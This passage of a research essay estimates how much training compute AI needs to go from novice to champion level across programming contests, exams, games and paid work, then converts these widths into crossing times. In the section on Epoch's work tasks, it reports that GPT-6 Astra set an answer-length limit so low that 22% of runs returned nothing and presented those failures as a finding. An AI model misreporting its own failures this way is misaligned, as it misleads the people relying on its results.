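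The best-known series of results comes from OpenAI's first reasoning models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested them in simulated Codeforces contests from late 2023 and 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models could submit ten solutions per problem, and OpenAI estimated each rating from how the model would have placed among the human contestants. Codeforces ratings work much like Elo. The table also includes the models' 2024 AIME scores from OpenAI's announcement of o1. The AIME is a 15-problem exam for strong American high school students.

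| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile | SDs from the median | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 | 11 | −1.2 | 9% |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62 | 0.3 | 45% |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 | 1.2 | 74% |
| o3 (early version) | 2,724 | 99.8 | 2.9 | |

When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) said it had raised training compute by "an additional order of magnitude". Epoch AI thinks this refers to reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI's chart shows an early version of o1 scoring about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little total training compute would probably do very badly.

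Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that the steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 each gained about 1 SD on both Codeforces and AIME. OpenAI has not said how much compute separates o1-preview from o1, but Greenblatt finds another factor of ten plausible. The table shows Codeforces gains of 0.9 and 1.7 SD for the two steps. If both were tenfold increases in compute, the average is about 1.3 SD per OOM, close to Greenblatt's general figure of 1.2.

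These figures give a rough estimate of the width of the human range. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active competitors. If that rank is the 99.8th percentile, there are about 100,000 competitors. The best of 100,000 people is about 4.3 SD above the median, so o3 was about 1.4 SD below the best competitor and o1-preview was about 4 SD below.

At 1.3 SD per OOM: 4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1 OOMs

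At 1 SD per OOM: 4 / 1 = 4 OOMs

The lower end of this range is slightly above the median Codeforces competitor, who is not a novice. The calculation also assumes that gains near the top come as easily as gains in the middle.

### Test-time compute and better problems

OpenAI changed more than reinforcement-learning compute between these models. According to OpenAI's o3 announcement, test-time reasoning also rose by an order of magnitude. OpenAI also used a learned scoring function to select o3's Codeforces submissions from 1,162 attempts at each problem. For one problem, only 6 attempts were correct, so ten picked at random would have had a 5% chance of including a correct one, but the scoring function's picks included one.

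An experiment with o1 suggests how much selecting among a model's programs can add to its rating. OpenAI trained o1 further on programming problems to make o1-ioi, which was rated 1,807. Rejecting programs that failed a problem's public tests raised the rating to 2,092, and OpenAI's full selection method raised it to 2,214. The total gain was 407 points, or about 0.6 SD, with no extra training. With full selection, o1-ioi was 0.8 SD below o3, about half of the 1.7 SD between plain o1 and o3. The rise in training compute from o1-ioi to o3 was also somewhat less than tenfold, because o1-ioi had been trained further than o1.

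Selecting among more attempts doesn't explain all of o3's lead. On the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI drew about 1,000 attempts per problem from o3, compared with 10,000 for each part of a problem from o1-ioi. With the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored 396 points, enough for a gold medal and at least 1.4 SD above o1-ioi. But o3's attempts were probably longer, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute.

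The training problems and methods changed too. Retraining o1 on harder programming problems added 134 rating points, a gain that depends on the choice of problems as well as the amount of compute. Greenblatt counts such improvements as effective compute and estimates that each new model is as good as one given ten times more of the old training, even if some of the gain came from better data or algorithms. If actual compute rose less than tenfold with each model, the human range would span less than 3 to 4 OOMs of physical compute.

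Khatri and colleagues found that storing the numbers in a model's final layer with more digits raised the highest success rate that one training method could reach from 52% to 61%. If their fitted curves are right, no amount of extra compute would have produced that gain at the old precision.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training curve

DeepSeek plotted R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME throughout training. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. A horizontal line on the plot shows the average score of human participants, which the final model far exceeded. That average could serve as the lower end of the human range, although AIME participants are already strong students. The plot has no line for the best contestants.

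According to Epoch AI, accuracy in DeepSeek's plot rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The width of the range depends heavily on where the rise begins. If it started at step 1, the 62-point gain would span 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 15.5 points per OOM. If accuracy did not rise until step 100, the same gain would span 2 OOMs.

The curve also jumps at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length. Accuracy rose sharply and answers got much longer. The later steps made up only about a fifth of the run. If their answers were on average twice as long as the earlier ones, they raised total reinforcement-learning compute by about 0.2 OOMs. Measuring the slope over this stretch would make the human range look very narrow, but the gain came largely from letting the model think for longer.

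### S-curves fitted to reinforcement-learning compute

Pre-training has had scaling laws for years, and researchers have recently tried to find equivalents for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on the question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. They fitted this equation to its success rate on problems they had kept out of training:

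R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the success rate the model approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

On a logarithmic axis this is the same S-shape as the logistic curve for benchmarks, with a steepness k of 2.3 × B, so

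Transition width ≈ 4.4 / k ≈ 1.9 / B

The preferred method, ScaleRL, had a B of 2.01, which gives a transition width of about 0.95 orders of magnitude (OOMs). With an older way of calculating the loss, B was 1.77 and the width was 1.1 OOMs.

That is far narrower than OpenAI's curve suggests. AIME accuracy in OpenAI's charts rises by about 60 points over 4 OOMs. If the scores ran from 0% to 100%, this would correspond to a B of about 0.3 and a transition width of 6.3 OOMs.

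The two results measure different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Khatri and colleagues followed individual runs of a small model that had already covered the lower part of the range by imitating written examples of reasoning. They also left out the first 1,500 chip-hours, when the success rate rises fastest. Their success rates level off at about 65%, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. A single run can make the transition over a narrow range of compute even if the human range is wide across many models and budgets, much as a single AlphaGo Zero run climbs faster than the compute frontier.

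The curve's ceiling matters more for the human range than its steepness does. If a champion scores above the ceiling, A, no amount of reinforcement learning of that kind will get the model to that score. Khatri and colleagues found three changes that raised the ceiling: a larger model, longer answers and larger batches of problems. A model with 17 billion active parameters passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The width of the human range in reinforcement-learning compute therefore depends on how much pre-training the model had.

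Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. Raising the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 also increases the compute the model uses at test time, so part of the improvement comes from thinking for longer.

When fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a long run, the power law that researchers use for pre-training predicted a ceiling of 100%, while the S-curve predicted 64.5%. The run leveled off near 65% after 100,000 chip-hours. This is good evidence for the S-curve, but the test only doubled the compute (0.3 OOMs), and estimating the human range requires predictions across several OOMs.

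### Does reinforcement learning scale poorly?

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot AIME accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with about 100 times more test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with about 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute. At the slower rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute.

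A later chart, which covers o1 and o3, supports the estimate. Accuracy on another version of the exam rose from about 26% to 88% over 4 OOMs. At 15 points per OOM, the step from a contestant who solves 5 of the 15 problems to one who solves 14 takes

(93 − 33) / 15 = 4 OOMs

According to OpenAI, a score of 13.9 would place a student among the top 500 in the United States. This is similar to the Codeforces width, although o1 reached 13.9 only when a scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. With one attempt per problem, it scored 11.1. The difference of 19 percentage points is worth about 1.3 OOMs of reinforcement-learning compute at Ord's rate.

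Ord suggests that 10 times more reinforcement learning is worth about 3 times more test-time compute, and checks this against OpenAI's charts. On these, o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, which fits the tenfold difference in their training. GPT-5 needs about a third as many as o3, but OpenAI had not published the difference in compute, so Ord can only say that the result would fit another tenfold increase.

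At a fixed amount of thinking, this exchange rate makes the human range much wider. Between o1 and o3, reinforcement-learning compute and test-time compute each rose by 1 OOM. By Ord's rate, the extra test-time compute is worth 2 OOMs of reinforcement learning, so the whole step is worth 3. If the 1.7 SD gain on Codeforces splits in the same proportion, reinforcement learning alone contributed about 0.55 SD per OOM. The 4 SD from o1-preview to the best competitor would then take about 7 OOMs of reinforcement learning instead of 3. The calculation extends an exchange rate from mathematics to programming, but it shows how much of the range's apparent narrowness could come from longer thinking.

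Ord thinks gains from reinforcement learning will soon require much more compute. The early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of it. A chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had matched pre-training compute by July 2025, and from that point the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

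That last figure is the weakest. Ord assumes, based partly on Jones's Hex experiments, that 100 times more pre-training is worth 1,000 times more test-time compute, but Jones's fitted trade-off gives about 250 times. If we double the orders of magnitude, as Ord does to convert test-time compute into reinforcement learning, 250 times becomes about 63,000 times, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude less than a million. Neither figure comes from experiments that varied all three kinds of compute in language models.

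Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence is thin. Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts whose original versions had no numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' results, ScaleRL's slope is more than twice that of the method DeepSeek used, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would cut a 7-OOM width to about 3.5 OOMs. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement-learning compute efficiently while it was a small part of total cost, and that developers have probably found better and more varied training problems since.

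Epoch AI agrees that more test-time compute is often the more efficient option for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But a model can't solve some tasks without more reinforcement learning, however long it thinks. If champions differ from good amateurs mainly on tasks like these, the width of the human range can't be found by converting test-time compute into reinforcement-learning compute.

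The test-time compute needed to reach a given score also changes over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score. The width of the human range, measured with a fixed number of tokens, could therefore differ between these two models even if their reinforcement-learning compute were the same.

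### Champion level and the missing compute figures

The early version of o3 was behind the best competitive programmers, who solved more than 85% of the problems in the test contests. Later, at the 2025 ICPC, the leading university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, The Decoder reported that year. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, so the test can no longer separate the best people from the best systems.

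Models have therefore reached champion level, but the compute figures are missing. Measuring the full width of the human range requires the reinforcement-learning compute of one model at a known lower human level and another at champion level, with the same amount of thinking at test time. The disclosures that Epoch AI and Khatri and colleagues collected fall well short of this.

| Model | Reinforcement-learning compute | Share of pre-training |
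|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 chip-hours | 3.75% |
| o1 and o3 (OpenAI) | o3 used 10 times as much as o1 | not disclosed |

The first two figures also leave out compute that other developers used. Before reinforcement learning, Microsoft trained its model on answers written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia trained its model partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia's model matched R1 and o1 on benchmarks, but much of the computation that found good ways of reasoning happened in R1's training. The figures for the chess networks that learned from Stockfish similarly leave out Stockfish's compute.

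DeepSeek comes closest to giving a usable figure, since it published both an accuracy curve and the settings behind it. Anyone who works out how many tokens each step used could calculate from the curve the compute between the average AIME participant and a score of 78%. The curve stops short of the best contestants because R1-Zero's training ended below their level. OpenAI's training curve covers more of the range, about 4 orders of magnitude. OpenAI's charts of score against tokens also allow comparisons at an equal amount of thinking, but only between finished models. The only compute ratio it has published for those models is the tenfold step from o1 to o3.

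## Whether the width is the same across domains

The width of the human range probably differs between domains. Game programs that learn mainly by playing themselves need roughly 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more training compute to get from the median player's level to the best player's. Language models on exams and programming contests seem to need about 4 to 6, and so do game networks that play without search. Some of the difference may come from how the systems train, because nobody has measured games and exams with the same method.

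### The widths side by side

Widths calculated from published slopes run from 0.7 OOMs for Go to 11 for chess, but they cover different parts of the human range. Where the data allow, the table gives the width from the median practitioner to the best of 2 million people, about 5 SD higher. For StarCraft II, exams, Codeforces and Go without search, this is 5 divided by the SDs gained per OOM. The other rows are based only on ratings or match results, so their widths run from an amateur level to the champion.

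| Domain | Median to best, in OOMs | Type of width | Compute counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | 1.1–1.8 | Mostly family | Physical |
| Go, with search | 1.5–3 | Mostly single-run | Physical |
| StarCraft II | 2.6 | Single-run | Physical |
| Codeforces | 3.8–5 | Family | Effective, reinforcement learning only |
| Exams such as the LSAT and GRE | 4.2–6.3 | Family, two models | Physical at 4.2, effective at 6.3 |
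| Go, without search | 5 | Guess | Not stated |
| Chess, without search | 5.8 | Family | Physical, without the compute behind the training data |

Some rows rest on much weaker evidence than others. The chess figure starts at a rating of 1,800, halfway between a beginner and a champion, and extrapolates from a slope that Ruoss and colleagues measured only above 2,025. The StarCraft II figure extrapolates from a gain over just 0.2 OOMs. The figure for Go without search is a guess by Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The lower Dota 2 figure starts from a model that beat strong amateurs, and the higher one starts from an agent some way above a beginner. The median player is probably between the two.

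GPQA has no row because its two groups were skilled non-experts and ordinary experts. Its width is 2.6 to 3.8 OOMs, and the top of that range is roughly equal to the smallest of the other widths.

With common end points, and with KataGo's ratings in place of AlphaGo Zero's, the largest width is about 6 times the smallest instead of 16 times. Correcting the single-run rows would shrink the spread a little more. In Dota 2, measuring the width from one run instead of separate runs understated it by about 0.5 OOMs. If the same correction applied to Go and StarCraft II, their widths would rise to about 2–3.5 and 3.1 OOMs, still below most of the language-model figures. Only a slope as shallow as the one Jones found in Hex would close the gap, and KataGo's record makes that unlikely for Go.

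Converting every row to effective compute is harder, because the conversion depends on scale. A reviewer of Davidson's takeoff report makes this point in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, using Droppo and Elibol's (2021) finding that loss falls as compute to the power 0.167 for their LSTM and 0.197 for their transformer. The same improvement in loss therefore takes 0.197/0.167 = 1.18 times as many OOMs with the LSTM as with the transformer. A width of 4 OOMs for transformers would be 4.7 for LSTMs, so even a perfectly measured width applies to only one kind of network.

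### What could explain the difference

Search during play is the most obvious candidate, but a fixed amount of search should not change the width much. If search adds the same Elo to weak and strong networks, reaching novice level and reaching champion level both take less training compute, and the ratio between the two amounts stays the same. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament, search added about 690 Elo to the weaker of two networks and 570 to the stronger. The networks came from different projects, but the result gives no sign that search helps strong networks more.

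Search narrows the width when compute per move grows along with training compute, as it did for both KataGo and OpenAI's reasoning models. Correcting for this raises the Go width to between 2.3 and 3.2 OOMs and the Codeforces width, by Ord's rough exchange rate, to about 9 OOMs. The correction therefore increases the difference between the two domains.

A test with a ceiling can make the range look wider than it is, because scores stop rising while skill still improves. Excluding the SAT, which leaves strong models little room to improve their scores, raises the average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 from 1.2 to about 1.4 standard deviations and narrows the exam width from 4.2–6.3 orders of magnitude to 3.6–5.5. The chess networks had a different ceiling, since they learned to copy a teacher rated 2,711. Go has no such limit near champion level, since KataGo kept improving well beyond it.

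The breadth of the skill probably matters more. An exam or a programming contest covers many topics, and a model may master some of them long before others. The widths of the topics and the distances between them combine roughly like the sides of a right triangle, as they do for the questions in a benchmark. If each topic took 2.5 OOMs, about as much as Go, and the topics' difficulties were spread over 3.5 OOMs, the whole exam would take

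√(2.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.3 OOMs

These inputs are invented, but a spread of that size is plausible. The difference between o1's physics and chemistry scores on GPQA corresponds to about 2.3 orders of magnitude on Epoch AI's trend line.

Training data could also explain part of the difference. A program that plays itself never runs short of games at its own level, but a language model can run short of suitable text and problems. A shortage limits the strongest systems most, so it widens the range by raising the compute needed to reach champion level. Plentiful human examples also widen the range, as in StarCraft II, by lowering the compute needed to reach novice level.

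When researchers kept the training method fixed, slopes hardly differed between Connect Four and Pentago, or between Starpilot and Craftax. Jones's differently shaped networks gained more than twice as much Elo per OOM in Hex. This suggests that the training setup explains much of the difference between domains. The slope in Oware was about a third shallower than in Connect Four, which may be a counterexample.

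### Estimates from human brains

Brain size gives another way to estimate the width, and the resulting ranges are narrow. People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests on average. If enlarging an AI model has the same effect as enlarging a brain, we can use this correlation to estimate how much ability each OOM of compute adds.

Davidson concluded in the *Takeoff speeds report*, after a few hours of reading the literature, that 10% more brain volume might add about 4.5 IQ points.

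1. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 increases of 10%, since ln(10)/ln(1.1) = 24.2.
2. At 4.5 points each, they add about 110 IQ points.
3. If the training data grow in proportion, a model ten times larger takes 100 times the compute.

On these assumptions, 2 OOMs span the range from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson's intuition was that this would take an AI from doing less than 20% of economically valuable tasks to doing nearly all of them.

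Greenblatt starts from almost the same correlation. An increase of one SD in brain size is about 12% more volume and is associated with 0.3 SD more IQ. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 such steps, which gives 6 SD per OOM of compute if compute is proportional to brain size, or 3 if the data grow too. Allowing for other uncertainties, such as whether larger brains have more connections per neuron, Greenblatt estimates 2 to 6 SD per OOM.

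The toy model by tickybob starts from the assumption that brain volume explains only 5% of the variation in test scores. For neuron counts to explain all of it, they would have to vary 4.47 times as much as they do (1/√0.05). The largest published estimate of their SD is 17%, so the inflated SD is 76%. The most able of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 SD above the median and would have

1 + 0.76 × 6.5 ≈ 5.9 times the median neuron count

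Squaring 5.9 gives about 35 times the compute, or 1.5 OOMs.

| Estimate | Span covered | OOMs | OOMs for 5 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, data grow with size | IQ 45 to 155 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Davidson, no extra data | IQ 45 to 155 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Greenblatt | 5 SD | 0.8–2.5 | 0.8–2.5 |
| tickybob | Median to best of 10 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The estimates are close to one another and to the widths for self-play games. But they all come from the same correlation between brain size and test scores, so the agreement adds little evidence.

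#### Does brain size cause the difference?

The calculations assume that brain size itself produces the extra ability correlated with it, but Greenblatt lists reasons to doubt this. Aging shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better-functioning. If size caused only half of the association, Davidson's 2 OOMs would become 4, about the same as the lower figure for exams.

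The calculations also go far beyond the data, since a tenfold increase is about 20 SD of brain size and no healthy person has a brain that many SDs from the average. Raphael Roche, commenting on tickybob's post, objected that differences in intelligence probably come mainly from how neurons connect. Roche noted that a language model gains nearly all of its ability during training, while its number of parameters stays the same.

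Correcting for neuron count would narrow the range. In a 1997 study of 94 brains that Davidson cites, an 85% increase in volume corresponded to only a 61% increase in neurons. If neurons do the computing, 10% more compute would correspond to about 5.8 IQ points, and the range would shrink from 2 OOMs to about 1.6. Davidson left this correction out to be cautious.

#### What an IQ point measures

The commenter tickybob cited bell-shaped test results as evidence about how intelligence varies. Mo Putera replied that test publishers rescale raw scores to have an average of 100 and an SD of 15. A score therefore reflects a person's rank in the population, and 10 points near 70 need not represent the same difference in ability as 10 points near 140. Another commenter, niplav, suggested that if ability depends on several factors multiplied together, it would have a long upper tail. The best people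 would then be further above the median than a bell curve implies, and reaching the top of the range would take more compute.

#### Do larger brains get more data?

Squaring the size assumes that a larger brain also learns from proportionally more experience. Davidson concedes that people with larger brains do not, which is why the estimate might be 1 order of magnitude instead of 2. The reviewer agrees that there is no evidence of extra data within a species, but sees some evidence of it across species. A cat has 250 million neurons in its cortex and reaches the standard milestone of searching for an object it has seen someone hide at about 2 weeks. Humans have 16.3 billion and reach it at about 8 months.

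Humans have 65 times as many neurons and take about 17 times as long to learn, so learning time grows roughly as the 0.7 power of neuron count. This is a weaker relationship than the roughly proportional one the reviewer describes. Greenblatt adds, however, that scaling an AI could work better than scaling a brain did, because developers can give a larger model more data.

Greenblatt gives more weight to how AI systems have improved in practice, and uses the brain figures only to raise the general estimate somewhat. That seems right, since plausible changes to the assumptions move the brain figures from less than 1 OOM to about 4.

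### The effective FLOP gap

An AI that has crossed the human range in one skill may be far behind in others. Davidson's effective FLOP gap, which covers all cognitive work, is the ratio of the compute needed to train an AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks to the compute needed for one that can readily do 20% of them, both with 2020 algorithms. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from doing it in 2020. An AI can "readily" do a task if organizations could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year.

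Davidson's best guess is about 4 OOMs, though 1 or 8 would not be surprising. The estimate combines several kinds of evidence, each weighted from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Suggested gap in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between domains | More than 3, best guess 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Range within one domain | More than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2–3, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
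| Length of the tasks an AI must train on | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size across animals | 3, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Obstacles to partial automation | Smaller | 4 |

The second row uses widths like the ones in the first table, about 4 OOMs for GPT models and 1 for Go. Davidson treats these widths as a soft lower bound, because crossing the human range in one domain is easier than crossing it in every domain that people get paid for.

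To estimate differences between domains, Davidson used Finnveden's extrapolated benchmark curves. On these curves, models pass 90% on the easiest test about 4 to 5 OOMs before they do on the hardest. Davidson reduced this gap to 3 OOMs to account for better scaling laws, then added 2 because paid work is more varied than the benchmarks. Training compute can also differ widely between models of similar size. AlphaStar, with 139 million parameters, took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, while OpenAI's first GPT model, with 117 million, took about 10¹⁹. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's, they could be 4 OOMs further away.

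The obstacles in the last row narrow the gap. Suppose all work consists of 100 small tasks, every job needs 90 of them, and a company can't use an AI for any part of a job until the AI can do 80 of the 90. Hardly any job would change until the AI could do most of the 100 tasks, and then nearly all would change at about the same time, so the 20% mark would come shortly before the 100% mark.

### The reviewer's objection

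The reviewer thinks the range within one domain is mostly the wrong evidence, because AI has already passed the best humans in many domains while barely starting in others. The range can be too wide, because it includes people who differ in motivation and practice, and hardly anyone except the very best earns a living from Go. It can also be too narrow, because it leaves out how much harder some domains are for AI than others.

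The reviewer pictures a landscape of intellectual work in which height is the compute an AI needs relative to people. The effective FLOP gap is the difference between the highest and lowest points. In an invented example, AI crosses the range of paid skill in translation between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP and in laboratory planning between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. Each width is 2 OOMs, but the gap from the first paid translator to the best laboratory planner is 6:

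Gap = distance between the starting points + width of the hardest domain = 4 + 2

The within-domain width is therefore one part of the gap. Differences between domains make up most of the gap if most skills are as narrow as Go, but the width of a single skill could matter just as much if most are as wide as the exam estimates suggest.

The reviewer also objects to averaging lower bounds. If one kind of evidence shows that the gap is at least 3 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, the gap is at least 5. By this reasoning, Davidson's lower bounds imply a gap larger than the best guess of 4. The gaps may also add up: 4 OOMs among language tasks and another 4 between language tasks and those that need reinforcement learning would make 8. The objection is sound where the figures are lower bounds, but those bounds do not include Davidson's obstacles to partial automation, which reduce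 the gap.

Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on which part is larger. They distinguish "crashing waves", in which AI improves suddenly on a few tasks at a time, from "rising tides", in which it improves gradually across many. Narrow widths with distant starting points would produce waves, while wide, overlapping ranges would produce a tide. They found mostly a tide in more than 17,000 evaluations by workers, covering over 3,000 tasks. This suggests that widths within a skill are large compared with the differences between skills. But the results are preliminary, and they cover only tasks that a language model can do in text, which excludes many of those the reviewer would expect to come last.

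### Epoch AI's work tasks

Even the best current models can have large gaps in ability between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering. That 6-point difference is larger than the 4 points between the first and third models on the overall index.

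In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported on six models that Epoch had tested on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two at the top of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests on regular staff work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but their work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models. The models did better on well-defined work,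 such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment.

Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The results therefore understate how much of the staff's work AI can do. Making basic charts is also an example of one skill reaching the human standard while neighboring skills still fall short.

Other assessments are compatible with this result. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* says high scores on several tests of paid work would mean that people delegate more to AI, but not that whole professions are automated. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets a lower bar, requiring an AI to be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. By that standard, Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, though well behind people in important areas.

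A model that meets 65% of the criteria can still be far from producing acceptable work. Suppose acceptable work must meet all ten of a task's criteria, and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. It would succeed in about 1% of attempts. To succeed half the time, it would have to meet each criterion 93% of the time. On a logistic curve with a steepness of 1 per OOM, going from 65% to 93% takes about 2 OOMs of compute. Real criteria are not independent, and some are much harder than others, so the true distance could be shorter or longer.

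## From compute width to crossing time

The crossing time is how long AI takes to get from novice to champion level in a skill. The simplest estimate divides the width of the human range by the yearly growth in effective compute:

Crossing time in years = width in OOMs / growth in OOMs per year

If the width is 3 OOMs and developers add 1.5 OOMs a year, AI crosses the range in two years. The growth rate is about as uncertain as the width. Estimates run from 0.5 OOMs a year in a simple forecast from 2023 to 6 OOMs in the first year after AI takes over AI research. Crossing 4 OOMs could therefore take anywhere from eight months to eight years.

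### How fast effective compute grows

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treats the effective compute of the largest training run as a product of three quantities:

Effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency multiply together, so their yearly growth in OOMs adds up. Davidson forecast all three for the period after "wake up", when companies and governments grasp how valuable advanced AI would be. Worldwide spending on AI chips would double about every three years, and the share of those chips used in the largest run would grow by 72% a year, compounded continuously. FLOP per dollar would double every three years at first, and algorithmic efficiency every 2.2 years.

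The forecast for algorithms was deliberately cautious. Most measurements available to Davidson showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, and Ho and colleagues later estimated a doubling every 8.4 months, or 0.43 OOMs a year. For hardware, Davidson cites an older forecast that extended the past trend of FLOP per dollar doubling every 2.5 years.

Spending on the largest runs is harder to track because many companies don't disclose it, but their revenue gives a rough guide. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

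| Component | Davidson's forecast, OOMs per year | Other estimate, OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 0.41 | 0.67 (revenue growth in 2025) |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.10 | 0.12 (past trend) |
| Algorithms | 0.14 | 0.43 (Ho and colleagues) |
| Total | 0.65 | 1.22 |

The second total is a 17-fold increase a year. Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses about 15-fold, or 1.2 OOMs. The close match is partly luck, since revenue is a poor proxy for training budgets. A company can borrow to train a model before it has any revenue, or spend most of its new revenue on running models for customers. With the 2026 revenue figure, the total would be 1.45 OOMs, or 28-fold. The algorithm estimate comes from models released before 2024 and may be too low for 2026.

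### Crossing times at a steady rate

The table converts three widths into crossing times at three growth rates. A width of 1.5 OOMs is the low end of the estimate for Go programs that search. A width of 4 OOMs is close to the low estimates for exams and programming contests, and 5.6 OOMs would be the width for Go if it had the same slope as Hex.

| Width | 0.5 OOMs a year (Davidson's simple model) | 1.2 OOMs a year (Greenblatt's current rate) | 6 OOMs a year (Greenblatt, after full automation) |
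|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOMs | 3 years | 1.3 years | 3 months |
| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 3.3 years | 8 months |
| 5.6 OOMs | 11 years | 4.7 years | 11 months |

The 0.5 OOMs a year is an average over a 4-OOM gap. In Davidson's simple model, growth starts at 0.7 OOMs a year and falls to 0.4 once the largest run can't use a bigger share of the world's chips. A width of 1.5 OOMs would fall entirely within the fast phase and take about two years instead of three.

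The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a model in which the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or 4 OOMs. OpenAI released GPT-5 about 2.4 years after GPT-4, which implies a rate of 1.7 OOMs a year. That is faster than Greenblatt's current rate and would shorten the crossing time in the middle row to 2.4 years.

The 6 OOMs is Greenblatt's median guess for progress in the first year after full automation, when AI can do so much of an AI company's research that removing all but five or ten people would slow progress by less than 5%. Greenblatt expects that year to bring roughly five years' worth of ordinary progress, which is 1.2 OOMs per year.

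Davidson's estimate for the same period is lower. In a passage reprinted on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's later blog, he starts with 20,000 researchers who double algorithmic efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He assumes the work is 100 times harder by the time AI can do it all, so a doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. If the developer can run 100 million copies of the AI, each as productive as a person, the first doubling takes about a month. At that rate, a year would bring twelve doublings, or 3.6 OOMs, and crossing a width of 4 OOMs would take 13 months.

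Neither rate can apply to skill at AI research itself. Greenblatt assumes that when full automation arrives, each copy of the AI is already about as good as the tenth-best human researcher. The right-hand column is therefore relevant only to skills at which the AI is much worse than it is at research.

### When growth itself speeds up

AI that helps with research should raise the growth rate before it automates research completely. Suppose growth starts at g OOMs a year and increases exponentially at a rate a, so that after t years it is g × e^(at). The OOMs gained by time T are the area under that curve:

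W = (g / a) × (e^(aT) − 1)

Solving for T gives the crossing time:

T = ln(1 + aW/g) / a

If the growth rate doubles every year, a is ln 2, or 0.69. With W = 4 and g = 1.2, aW/g is 2.31, and T is ln(3.31)/0.69, or 1.7 years. When a is close to zero, T is approximately W/g. If growth slows down, a is negative.

| Width | Growth halves each year | Growth stays at 1.2 | Growth doubles each year | Growth doubles every 6 months |
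|---|---|---|---|---|
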